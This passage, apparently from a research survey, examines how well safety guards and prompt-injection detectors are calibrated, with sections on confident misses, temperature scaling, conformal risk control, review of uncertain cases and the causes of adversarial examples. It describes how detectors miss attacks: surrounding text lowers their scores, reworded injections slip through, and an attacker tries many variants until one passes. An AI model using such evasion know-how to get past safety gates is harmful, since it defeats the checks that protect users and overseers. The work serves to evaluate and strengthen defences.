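Further training can improve calibration, though perhaps not enough. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to be robust to changes in wording, which reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23% afterwards. *UniGuard* (2026) found that an uncalibrated guard's confidence was unstable when the type of task changed, for example from checking chat to checking agents, so a threshold chosen for one task may not suit another.

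Outsiders cannot test the calibration of many commercial gates. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard* that these are often proprietary services that return a verdict without a usable probability. The three open guards in their study missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs, averaged over 13 datasets, while their average false-alarm rates were 6% to 10%. When misses are this common, an operator needs to know how a guard scores the harmful inputs it misses, which an ECE averaged over all inputs does not show.

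### Confidence on missed attacks

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured the scores that three small published prompt-injection detectors gave to attacks they missed. In prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that an AI system will process, such as an email or web page, to divert the system from the user's task. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2, from the company ProtectAI, and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each returns a probability p that the input is an attack.

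For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that gave a false-alarm rate of 1% on 399 harmless prompts from a clean benchmark. He then kept it fixed on five sets of inputs, as an operator might after installing a detector. The sets were the clean benchmark itself, documents with harmful injected text such as scams, documents with instructions that hijack the task without harmful wording, jailbreak prompts, and harmless prompts containing suspicious words. The last set has no attacks to miss, so the miss rates come from the other four:

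| Detector | Threshold | Clean benchmark | Harmful text in documents | Hijacking instructions in documents | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.004 | 53% | 22% | 69% | 1% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.021 | 84% | 90% | 97% | 8% |

To measure how confident the misses were, Biswas defined the severity

S = mean of (1 − p) over the attacks that score below the threshold

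A severity of 1 means every missed attack had a score of 0. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses. Shrinking Prompt-Guard-2 from 86 million to 22 million parameters produced many more misses but hardly changed their severity.

The low thresholds make this constancy less surprising. A missed attack must score below the threshold t, so its severity must exceed 1 − t. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 has a threshold of 0.004, so the severity had to be above 0.996, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed any value between 0.5 and 1. Biswas acknowledges this limit and adds that the missed attacks had mean scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, between two and thirty times lower than the thresholds. Most misses were therefore not borderline even on the detectors' compressed scales, but severity is much less informative here than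 for a gate with a higher threshold.

Many of the missed attacks worked. Biswas gave the injected documents to two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, and 41% of the injections succeeded against one and 43% against the other. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had missed 53% to 60% of the successful injections, depending on the target model, and ProtectAI-v2 had missed 64% to 68%. Missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones, so the detectors' misses were not just attacks that would have failed anyway.

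Choosing a new threshold would help some detectors but not others. On the hijacking instructions, ProtectAI-v2 had a ROC AUC of 0.42, so it scored harmless documents higher than attacks more often than not. When its threshold was reset to allow 1% false alarms on those documents, it missed 99% of the attacks. Biswas also tested a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model as a judge. It missed 80.5% of the hijacking instructions at its fixed threshold, but its ROC AUC was 0.91, so a better threshold would let it distinguish most attacks from harmless documents.

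### Why a small pooled error can hide missed attacks

A pooled ECE is one calculated over attacks and harmless inputs together. Biswas proves that it can be arbitrarily small while the severity is close to 1. His version of the ECE compares the mean attack probability in each bin with the share of attacks there. Let y be 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless input. Within a bin, the difference between the mean score and the share of attacks is the sum of p − y divided by the number of inputs in the bin. Weighting each bin by its size cancels that division, which gives

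pooled ECE = (1/N) × Σ_b |Σ_{i in b} (p_i − y_i)|

where N is the number of inputs and b runs over the bins.

Suppose the detector misses m attacks and gives each a score of at most e. The severity averages numbers that are all at least 1 − e, so it is also at least 1 − e. A missed attack with score p changes the sum in its bin by 1 − p, which is at most 1, so the m attacks together add at most m/N to the pooled ECE. If all the other inputs are harmless and score 0, the whole pooled ECE is at most m/N. Adding more of these harmless inputs brings it as close to zero as one likes without changing the severity. A pooled ECE above zero, however small, therefore cannot rule out misses in which the detector was almost certain that the attack was harmless. The same argument applies to an ECE based on confidence in the chosen verdict, because one wrong verdict also adds at most 1/N to that ECE.

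For example, suppose that a detector gives all of 10,000 inputs a score of 0.01 and that 20 of them are attacks. All the inputs fall into one bin with a mean score of 0.01 and an attack share of 0.002, so the pooled ECE is the difference, 0.008. On the attacks alone, the ideal score is 1, so the average error is 0.99. The missed attacks lower the pooled ECE, which would be 0.01 with no attacks and zero with 100.

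Biswas found a similar contrast in real scores. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on documents with harmful injected text, the pooled ECE was 0.062 and the error on attacks alone was 0.907. The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so attacks made up 7.2% of it. Weighting the attack error by that share gives 0.065, close to the pooled ECE. The pooled figure was low mainly because attacks were a small part of the test set, and they would usually be an even smaller part of real traffic.

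### What the error on attacks measures

The attack-only error is the average of 1 − p over all attacks, caught or missed, where p is the detector's score for an attack. A value of 0.907 means that the attacks had a mean score of 0.093, not that the detector missed 91% of them. With its threshold at 0.004, the detector caught 78%.

Biswas calls the attack-only figure a calibration error, but calibration usually concerns all inputs with a given score, not just the attacks. If the detector in the example gave all 10,000 inputs a score of 0.002, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 0.2% of them are attacks, but its error on the attacks would rise to 0.998. The attack-only error therefore also measures how poorly a detector recognises attacks, and a large value does not prove that the probabilities are wrong.

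The pooled errors in the two studies are not directly comparable either, because Liu and colleagues group inputs by confidence in the chosen verdict, while Biswas groups them by probability of attack. Suppose 100 inputs score 0.9 and all are harmful, while another 100 score 0.1 and 20 of those are harmful. By the first method, all 200 verdicts have a confidence of 0.9 and 180 are correct, so the ECE is zero. By the second, the inputs fall into two bins, each with a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. In the first method, underconfidence about harmful inputs cancels out overconfidence about harmless-looking ones, even though these errors have very different consequences for a safety gate.

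### Harmful wording and injected instructions

To find out why the detectors missed so many injections, Biswas varied two things separately. The instruction had either harmful wording or harmless wording that would still hijack the task, and it appeared either alone or inside a document. A detector that recognised injections as such should give a higher score to an instruction hidden in a document, whatever its wording. The mean attack probabilities were:

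| Detector | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.226 | 0.086 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the structure of an injection. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 fits this description best, since its scores depended heavily on whether the wording was harmful and much less on where the instruction appeared. ProtectAI-v2, by contrast, scored harmless wording higher than harmful wording when the instruction stood alone, and a surrounding document lowered both scores. None of the detectors scored an instruction substantially higher when it was hidden in a document than when it stood alone.

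A further test ruled out extra length as the reason for ProtectAI-v2's lower scores. Biswas surrounded the same instructions with either a coherent document or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, the mean score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. Ordinary text around the instruction made ProtectAI-v2 less likely to flag it, a serious weakness in a tool meant to check documents. Biswas also reports that rewording injections as ordinary prose raised the miss rates of both detectors he tried it on, although many of the reworded attacks no longer worked.

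Biswas describes the experiment as exploratory. He is the study's only author, and he tested only three dedicated detectors, two of them from the same family. The main comparison included 60 harmful injections and 150 hijacking ones. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 22% of the harmful injections, with a 95% interval of 12% to 33%. All the documents came from one benchmark, and the injected instruction was always at the end. Half of the inputs had 19 tokens or fewer, including the instruction, while emails and web pages are usually much longer. If surrounding text continues to lower ProtectAI-v2's scores at greater lengths, its miss rate on real documents could be higher than the 65% to 69% Biswas measured.

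## Correcting scores and handing over uncertain cases

Developers can correct a guard's scores without retraining the network. They run the guard on labelled examples kept out of its training, then use the labels to fit a simple function that turns each score into a more accurate one. Operators can also pass a case to a human or a stronger model instead of letting the guard decide, which is called abstention.

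### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides every logit z by the same positive number, the temperature T:

corrected score = sigmoid(z / T)

A logit of 6 gives a score of 0.998. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 4 reduces it to 1.5 and the score to 0.82, which is correct if 82% of the requests with a logit of 6 are harmful. Temperatures above 1 pull all scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 push them towards 0 or 1. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out examples.

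The correction is monotone, so a higher logit always gives a higher corrected score. With a temperature of 4, the score of a harmless prompt with a logit of −1 rises from 0.27 to 0.44, and the score of an attack with a logit of −3 rises from 0.05 to 0.32. The harmless prompt still scores higher. Every threshold on the corrected scores blocks exactly the same inputs as some threshold on the original scores, so the correction doesn't change the ROC AUC or the available combinations of miss rate and false-alarm rate.

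Temperature scaling also keeps the sign of each logit, so verdicts can change only at thresholds other than 0.5. If a gate blocks at 0.01 and the operator keeps that threshold after scaling with a temperature of 4, the gate will block every input with an original logit above −18.4 instead of −4.6. Lowering the threshold without scaling could have the same effect. Scaling is useful because it lets the operator treat the scores as probabilities and calculate a threshold from how harmful each of the two errors is.

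*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, illustrates the limit of correcting scores. Temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE of two fine-tuned detectors, but their false-alarm rates on harmless prompts that resemble attacks stayed at 38.3% and 47.0%. These rates could not change at a threshold of 0.5, because temperature scaling does not move scores across 0.5. The paper adds that no monotone correction, which keeps scores in the same order, could have separated those prompts from the attacks they outscore.

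### Corrections with more freedom

Platt scaling fits a slope a and a constant b, and returns sigmoid(a × z + b). Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is zero. The constant lets Platt scaling correct a guard that leans towards one verdict, which temperature scaling cannot do. Isotonic regression replaces the sigmoid with a step function that never decreases as the score rises. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) describes it as a more flexible alternative to the other two. This flexibility also makes it easier to overfit a small set of examples. Isotonic regression can give neighbouring inputs the same score, but neither it nor Platt scaling with a positive slope can reverse their order.

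Contextual calibration, the correction Liu and colleagues used, is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a constant set by the model's response to a blank input. Because the constant comes from that one response instead of labelled examples, an unusual response, like WildGuard's, shifts every score.

### Safety-Flag

Hu measured how much a single temperature can achieve and what it leaves unchanged by testing six general-purpose LLMs and four dedicated guards on the same items. The test set, Safety-Flag, draws 198 to 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, and about half of the items are harmful. The benchmarks cover harmful answers, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, immoral actions, jailbreaks, offensive dialogue and implicit hate speech. The general-purpose models chose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag), and Hu took the probability of the chosen letter as the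 model's confidence.

Averaged over the six general models, confidence was 94% and accuracy 74%. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
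| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, averaged over the splits. No verdict changed, so Llama still flagged 85% of harmless items, and OLMo still missed 54% of harmful ones even though its ECE before correction was among the lowest. Llama's temperature was high because only 54% of its verdicts were correct, so the best a temperature could do was pull its scores close to 0.5. A correction with a constant might have helped more, because most of Llama's mistakes were in the same direction.

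Part of that bias came from the format of the question. When Hu swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest, the benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%. On the benchmark of immoral actions, the same swap lowered OLMo's miss rate from 80% to 2% but raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%. The extreme error rates in the table therefore depend on both the model and the prompt. Rewording the instruction without moving the letters had less effect and preserved the direction of the errors in 11 of 12 comparisons.

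The dedicated guards had fewer false alarms than the average general model, but two of them missed far more harm. This comparison leaves out the benchmark of immoral actions, which the guards were not built to judge:

| Guard | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
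| Average of the general models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of its misses. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each model's training data overlaps with one benchmark.

Hu also calculated which general model would have the lowest expected loss at different base rates. If 1% of items are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it is OLMo, because it rarely blocks harmless items, even though it misses more than half of the harmful ones. Its expected loss is equivalent to about 0.15 false alarms per item. Letting everything through would reduce that to 0.10, so none of the six models would be worth using at these thresholds.

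### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mixture of benchmarks, the most favourable case, and only for the general models. The gains were much smaller when Liu and colleagues applied each guard's temperature to benchmarks other than the one used to choose it. The two studies used different models, so the change of benchmark may not explain the whole difference, but experiments with image classifiers also suggest that a temperature helps less on data unlike those used to choose it.

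*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures on images of some subtypes of each class and tested them on other subtypes of the same classes. In one dataset, correction reduced the ECE on new subtypes from 21.7% to 17.8%, compared with a corrected ECE of 1.4% on familiar subtypes. The best result among the four datasets was a fall from 19.3% to 8.3% on new subtypes, still six times the error on familiar ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections can make calibration worse when images are severely distorted.

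A similar failure appears in prompt-injection detection. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on 2,000 examples and tested it on 47,611 others, 88% of them attacks. The negative log-likelihood fell from 5.06 to 1.10, which is still worse than scoring every input 0.5. They also tested Jev, a commercial model trained to return calibrated probabilities for software decisions. Without correction, its negative log-likelihood was 1.43, and it missed 65% of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5.

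Training for robustness may make some corrections unnecessary. In *Guarding the Meaning*, guards trained to classify a text the same way when it is reworded were calibrated about as well as ordinary guards with temperature scaling, or better. Such training changes the network, so it can also improve how the guard ranks inputs.

### Training a guard to predict a probability

*ProbGuard*, the guard that forecasts whether an unfinished answer will turn out unsafe, makes calibration the goal of training. For each training target, the researchers had a chatbot complete the same few opening tokens 16 times with random sampling, and a judge model labeled each answer. If the judge labeled 4 of the 16 unsafe, the target was 0.25.

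For each token of the answer so far, ProbGuard takes in the chatbot's 50 most likely candidates, weighted by their probabilities, whereas an ordinary guard receives only the token that the chatbot picked. The guard's input therefore differs between an opening where refusal was almost as likely as compliance and one where the chatbot was certain to comply. ProbGuard does not need the chatbot's hidden states, so the same guard can work with different chatbots.

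The researchers compared ProbGuard with 13 alternatives, including Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, guards designed to check unfinished answers, probes on hidden states, and chatbots asked to estimate the risk themselves. They tested three chatbots on 1,000 prompts from each of three datasets, using ten tokens of each answer. ProbGuard's average Brier score was 0.029, compared with 0.142 for the best alternative, Qwen3Guard-stream, and its average ECE was 3.7%, compared with 13.1%. The paper claims the best calibration in all nine combinations of chatbot and dataset. Its results support this for the Brier score, but in one combination a probe called ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE, 9.4% against 9.9%.

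The comparison favours ProbGuard because most of the alternatives were trained to label existing text, not to forecast how it would continue. The same judge model produced both the training and test targets, so any systematic error by the judge would count as correct. The judge agreed with one dataset's labels 94% of the time. Targets based on sixteen samples are also rough, and using 128 samples instead moved 3.6% of them across the threshold.

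Most of the gain seems to come from the targets. A version trained on the same targets, but with only the tokens the chatbot picked, had a Brier score of 0.016 on Qwen3-8B's answers to one dataset. The full version scored 0.014, and Qwen3Guard-stream scored 0.115. The additional probabilities helped more on Llama 3's answers, lowering the Brier score from 0.029 to 0.023.

The researchers also tested ProbGuard against six jailbreak methods attacking Qwen3-8B, using the guard to stop the chatbot's answers after ten tokens. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time on one set of 100 harmful requests and 38% on another. ProbGuard reduced these rates to 0.8% and 0.7%, and Llama Guard 3 reduced them to 3.7% and 1.2%. The attacks targeted the chatbot and did not adapt to ProbGuard. The researchers did not report a false-alarm rate on ordinary requests alongside these results, and a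 guard could block more attacks by stopping more answers of every kind.

### Conformal risk control

Even a well-calibrated guard does not come with a limit on its miss rate. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, sets the threshold so that the average error stays below a chosen level α. It works with any score, calibrated or not. To limit the miss rate, the operator collects n harmful examples and counts, for each possible threshold t, the number M(t) that the gate would let through. The operator then takes the highest threshold for which

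(M(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 harmful examples and a limit of 1%, the gate may miss at most 9 of them, so the threshold must be just below the tenth-lowest score. The smallest limit available with n harmful examples is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 examples and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Suppose the next harmful input joins the 999 examples, and all 1,000 are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new input is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so if a threshold lets at most 10 of them through, the chance that the new one gets through is at most 1%. Because the operator has to choose the threshold before the new input arrives, the formula adds 1 to the number of misses, as if the new input were a miss. The argument also requires that raising the threshold can never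 remove a miss.

In experiments that satisfy the assumption, the measured error rate is close to the chosen limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses, and the average over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test images was 9.87%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the limit applies to an average over possible calibration sets as well as future inputs, so an unlucky calibration set can give a higher rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the miss rate of the chosen gate is below α with high probability. It applies this to chat models used as judges, and where no score is available it searches for a suitable prompt instead of a threshold.

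A weak classifier can also meet the limit, but only by blocking a large share of inputs. If many attacks score lower than ordinary prompts, as they did for some of the detectors Biswas tested, the threshold needed for a 1% miss rate is so low that the gate blocks most harmless inputs too.

### Which rate the guarantee limits

*CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate a mobile phone. It limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed, for example to 1%. This differs from limiting the miss rate or the share of executed actions that are harmful. If only 1 proposed action in 10,000 is harmful, a gate that executes everything meets the 1% limit but misses every harmful action. If a gate executes half of the proposed actions, it can meet the limit even when 2% of the actions it executes are harmful.

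Averages can also hide the most dangerous errors. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that change part of an agent's action, such as the account that receives a payment. Destination fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on the error rate across all fields therefore allows an error rate of about 8% in destination fields if there are no errors elsewhere. In one benchmark, a gate with an overall limit of 10% had an error rate of only 2.9%, but let through every attack on a destination field.

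The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1% limit on destination fields, error rates across six language models were between 0% and 0.3%. But the gate blocked so much that utility, a measure of how much legitimate work gets done, was only 9% to 15%, even though the score in this comparison had access to the attacker's text. Each test had at most 22 calibration examples for passwords and other credentials. The smallest error limit available for these fields averaged 6.7% for one model and 63.6% for another, so the method has to pool such rare fields with others.

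### An attacker breaks the assumption

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption if future inputs arise in the same way as the calibration examples, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that way. Suppose a gate has a true miss rate of 1% on the kind of attack used for calibration, and an attacker tries 500 versions. If each had an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass is 99.3%. The attacker can then send that version repeatedly, and the gate will miss it every time.

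Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a limit for inputs that differ from the calibration data. The limit is α plus the sum of the distances between the new input's distribution and that of each calibration example, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. With 1,000 calibration examples, a distance of 0.001 from each adds up to 1, and the limit no longer rules anything out. An operator who knows how the mixture of inputs has changed can restore the guarantee by weighting the examples to match. The operator can also count an example as a miss if any change from a known list would get it past the gate, but this covers only the listed changes and requires checking all of them. Certificates for whole regions of inputs, discussed later, address the same problem.

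Rahman and colleagues tested their gate under unfamiliar attacks, including one in which the attacker picks the least detectable of several prompts. The gate stayed within its limits in all eight changed conditions they summarise, but they use the word "certificate" only when the data are exchangeable or they have recalibrated the gate on the new condition. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead uses conformal decision theory, which adjusts the system's caution after each observed loss. This limits the long-run average loss without any assumption about the inputs, but the operator must find out about misses, and the limit does not prevent a single disastrous one.

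### When abstention helps

Costs also determine which cases to hand over. Let C_review be the cost of a review, and assume for the moment that the reviewer is always right. With C_miss and C_fa again as the costs of a miss and a false alarm, review is the cheapest choice when the probability of harm p lies between

C_review / C_miss and 1 − C_review / C_fa

Lan and colleagues use illustrative penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. With these penalties, the gate should allow inputs that score below 0.005, block those that score above 0.5 and send everything in between for review.

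Abstention helps if the guard's mistakes are concentrated among its less confident verdicts. Hu tested this by removing the less confident half of each model's verdicts, as if a human had reviewed them, and measuring the error rate in the other half. On average, it fell from 26% to 15%, with large differences between models. The last column follows from Hu's error rates:

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate in the more confident half | Share of all errors left in that half |
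|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 36% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 38% |

Temperature scaling would not change any of these figures, because it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence. Better-calibrated scores can also be less useful for deciding when to abstain. When Hu asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, the answers were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, but worse at separating correct verdicts from mistakes. Few operators could review half of their traffic, since that would mean 500,000 reviews for every million exchanges.

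### Why abstention fails for confident misses

The reviewer never sees attacks that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. With the costs above, an attack that scores 0.001 has an expected cost of only 0.1 if let through, judged by its score. That is less than the 0.5 cost of a review, so the gate lets it through. A temperature of 4 would raise the score to 0.15 and send the attack to review, along with every harmless prompt that had the same score. The gate would then hand over all inputs with an original logit between −21 and 0.

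Lan and colleagues measured how much review it would take to catch such attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 93% of the attacks in their test, with a mean score of 0.011. Temperature scaling raised the mean to 0.29, but the detector still missed the same 39,119 attacks. The researchers then sent increasing numbers of inputs to GPT-5.5 for review, starting with the least confident verdicts. To cut the overall miss rate to 1%, they had to send 91.9% of all inputs for the larger Prompt-Guard-2, 92.5% for the smaller one and 92.6% for Jev.

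These percentages do not predict the review workload in ordinary traffic, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks and a detector that misses most of them has to hand over nearly everything. In traffic with few attacks, the workload would depend on how many harmless inputs score as low as the missed attacks. In this test, reviewing only a narrow band of uncertain cases would have left most of the missed attacks undetected.

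The reviewer also made mistakes. Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to avoid misses even if that meant many false alarms, and it flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in the calibration examples. In the main test, the combined systems blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs at the 1% miss rate. Review took 3.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.04 seconds for the detector.

To find confident misses, an operator has to select cases for review by something other than the guard's confidence. The operator could review every action that could do serious damage, such as a payment to a new account, whatever its score, or could review a random sample. Checking a random 1% of allowed inputs would find only about 1% of the confident misses, too few to provide much direct protection, but over time it would give the operator an estimate of how many there are.

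## Why small changes to an input can reverse the verdict

An attacker can take a harmful input that a safety gate blocks and look for a change that lowers the input's score without altering its meaning or effect. For images, a change too small for people to notice is often enough. Most research on why this works is about image classifiers, partly because the size of a change to an image is easy to measure.

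### How small changes add up

Small changes can fool even a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate of the input x by at most e. To lower the logit as much as possible, the attacker subtracts e from every coordinate with a positive weight and adds e to every coordinate with a negative one. Each coordinate then lowers the logit by e times the size of its weight, so

largest change in the logit = e × Σ_i |w_i|

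With 4,096 coordinates, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and e = 0.01, the logit can move by 4.1. A harmful input with a logit of 2 and a score of 0.88 can drop to a logit of −2.1 and a score of 0.11, although no coordinate has changed by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.1 and a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the logit would typically move by only 0.06. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise well and still fail against an attacker.

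This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers favour components such as ReLUs that behave almost linearly and are easy to train. To test this, they treated each network as linear around a given image and shifted every pixel by e in whichever direction raised the loss. They used e = 0.25 on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, which left the digits easy for people to read. One type of network misclassified 89.4% of the changed digits, compared with about 1% normally.

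Deep networks are not as linear as this explanation assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's response bends more often along the direction of such an attack than along a random direction, and concluded that the explanation's basic assumption is false. But small effects can add up even if the response is not exactly linear, so the finding does not explain why the attacks work so well. In a linear decision head the effects add up exactly, but an attacker can change the head's input only by changing the input to the encoder.

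### Predictive but fragile features

The linear explanation leaves open why a network relies on patterns that such small changes can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that it does so because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can perceive it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. A fragile feature is useful but not robust. For example, a coordinate that averages +0.005 on harmful inputs and −0.005 on harmless ones carries some information, but an attacker who can shift it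 by 0.01 can reverse what it indicates. A classifier that combines many such coordinates can still be accurate.

To find out whether attacks exploit fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training photographs in CIFAR-10. They chose a new class at random for each photograph and made small changes until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the photograph with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might have the label "frog". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

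In a harder version of the experiment, all members of a class received the same wrong label. If every dog were labelled a frog, a network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs frogs. Accuracy on real photographs was still 43.7%, so the small changes must have contained patterns that help to classify them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns belong to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose, and are not quirks of the dataset.

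Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found many attacks that fragile features do not explain, though Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed that such features explain every attack. They attacked one network and measured how the same changes affected four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. An attack that exploits a pattern in the data should affect all five networks, so one that has little effect on the other four suggests a flaw in the first network's weights. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, 64% of the successful attacks had little effect on the other networks. When the limit was 8/255, 0.2% did.

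A repeat of the relabelling experiment used attacks designed not to work on other networks. A network trained on those pictures classified 11.3% of real photographs correctly, about the same as guessing. Fragile features therefore explain most of the larger changes in these tests, but many of the smallest ones exploit flaws in a single network.

### Limited data

A classifier trained on too little data can be accurate but still vulnerable to small changes in its input. Suppose each input has 4,096 coordinates, which average +1 on harmful inputs and −1 on harmless ones, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 3. A linear classifier that uses a single harmful example as its weights errs on fewer than one in a billion new inputs, because the noise largely cancels out over so many coordinates.

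Most of each weight is noise, and the weights average about 2.5 in absolute value. Shifting every coordinate by 0.5 therefore moves the logit by about 5,200, more than the logit's typical size of 4,100, and reverses about 95% of the verdicts. If the classifier uses the average of nine examples, the noise in the weights shrinks to a third, so the same shift moves the logit by only about 2,400 and reverses almost no verdicts.

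Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that for data of this kind, one example can be enough to train an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates, whatever the learning method. But when every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value can be robust without this increase.

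### High-dimensional geometry

In high-dimensional spaces, even very rare errors can lie close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A deliberate search still found errors, on average 0.18 away from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

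They also proved a limit that applies to every classifier of these spheres. If it misclassifies a share m of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − m) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. The errors can be avoidable, however. A simpler network trained on unlimited data learned to separate the spheres perfectly, while the same network trained on a million examples remained vulnerable. Geometry made its remaining errors easy to reach, but a lack of data had caused them.

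*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proved that even perfect classifiers are vulnerable if each class is spread widely enough over the space of possible inputs. Real images do not seem to meet this condition. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at several resolutions and found that classes became more concentrated as resolution increased, yet attacks became easier. The study does not establish whether the data or the design of the networks causes this. The trend also fits the linear explanation, because more pixels mean more small effects to add up.

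According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), geometry alone probably does not explain attacks on real classifiers. The relabelling experiment supports this view, because geometry does not explain why a network trained on attacked pictures would learn to classify unaltered ones.

### Overlapping features in the representation

Another explanation concerns the representation that the decision head reads. Networks can represent more features than the representation has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, with each direction of length 1, then measuring feature j gives

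a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i × (v_i·v_j)

The summed interference from other features is usually small because an ordinary input activates few features at once, but an attacker can choose an input that activates an unusual combination. If 100 unrelated features each have an overlap of −0.05 with the direction for "harmful", activating all of them at strength 1 lowers the harm reading by 5.

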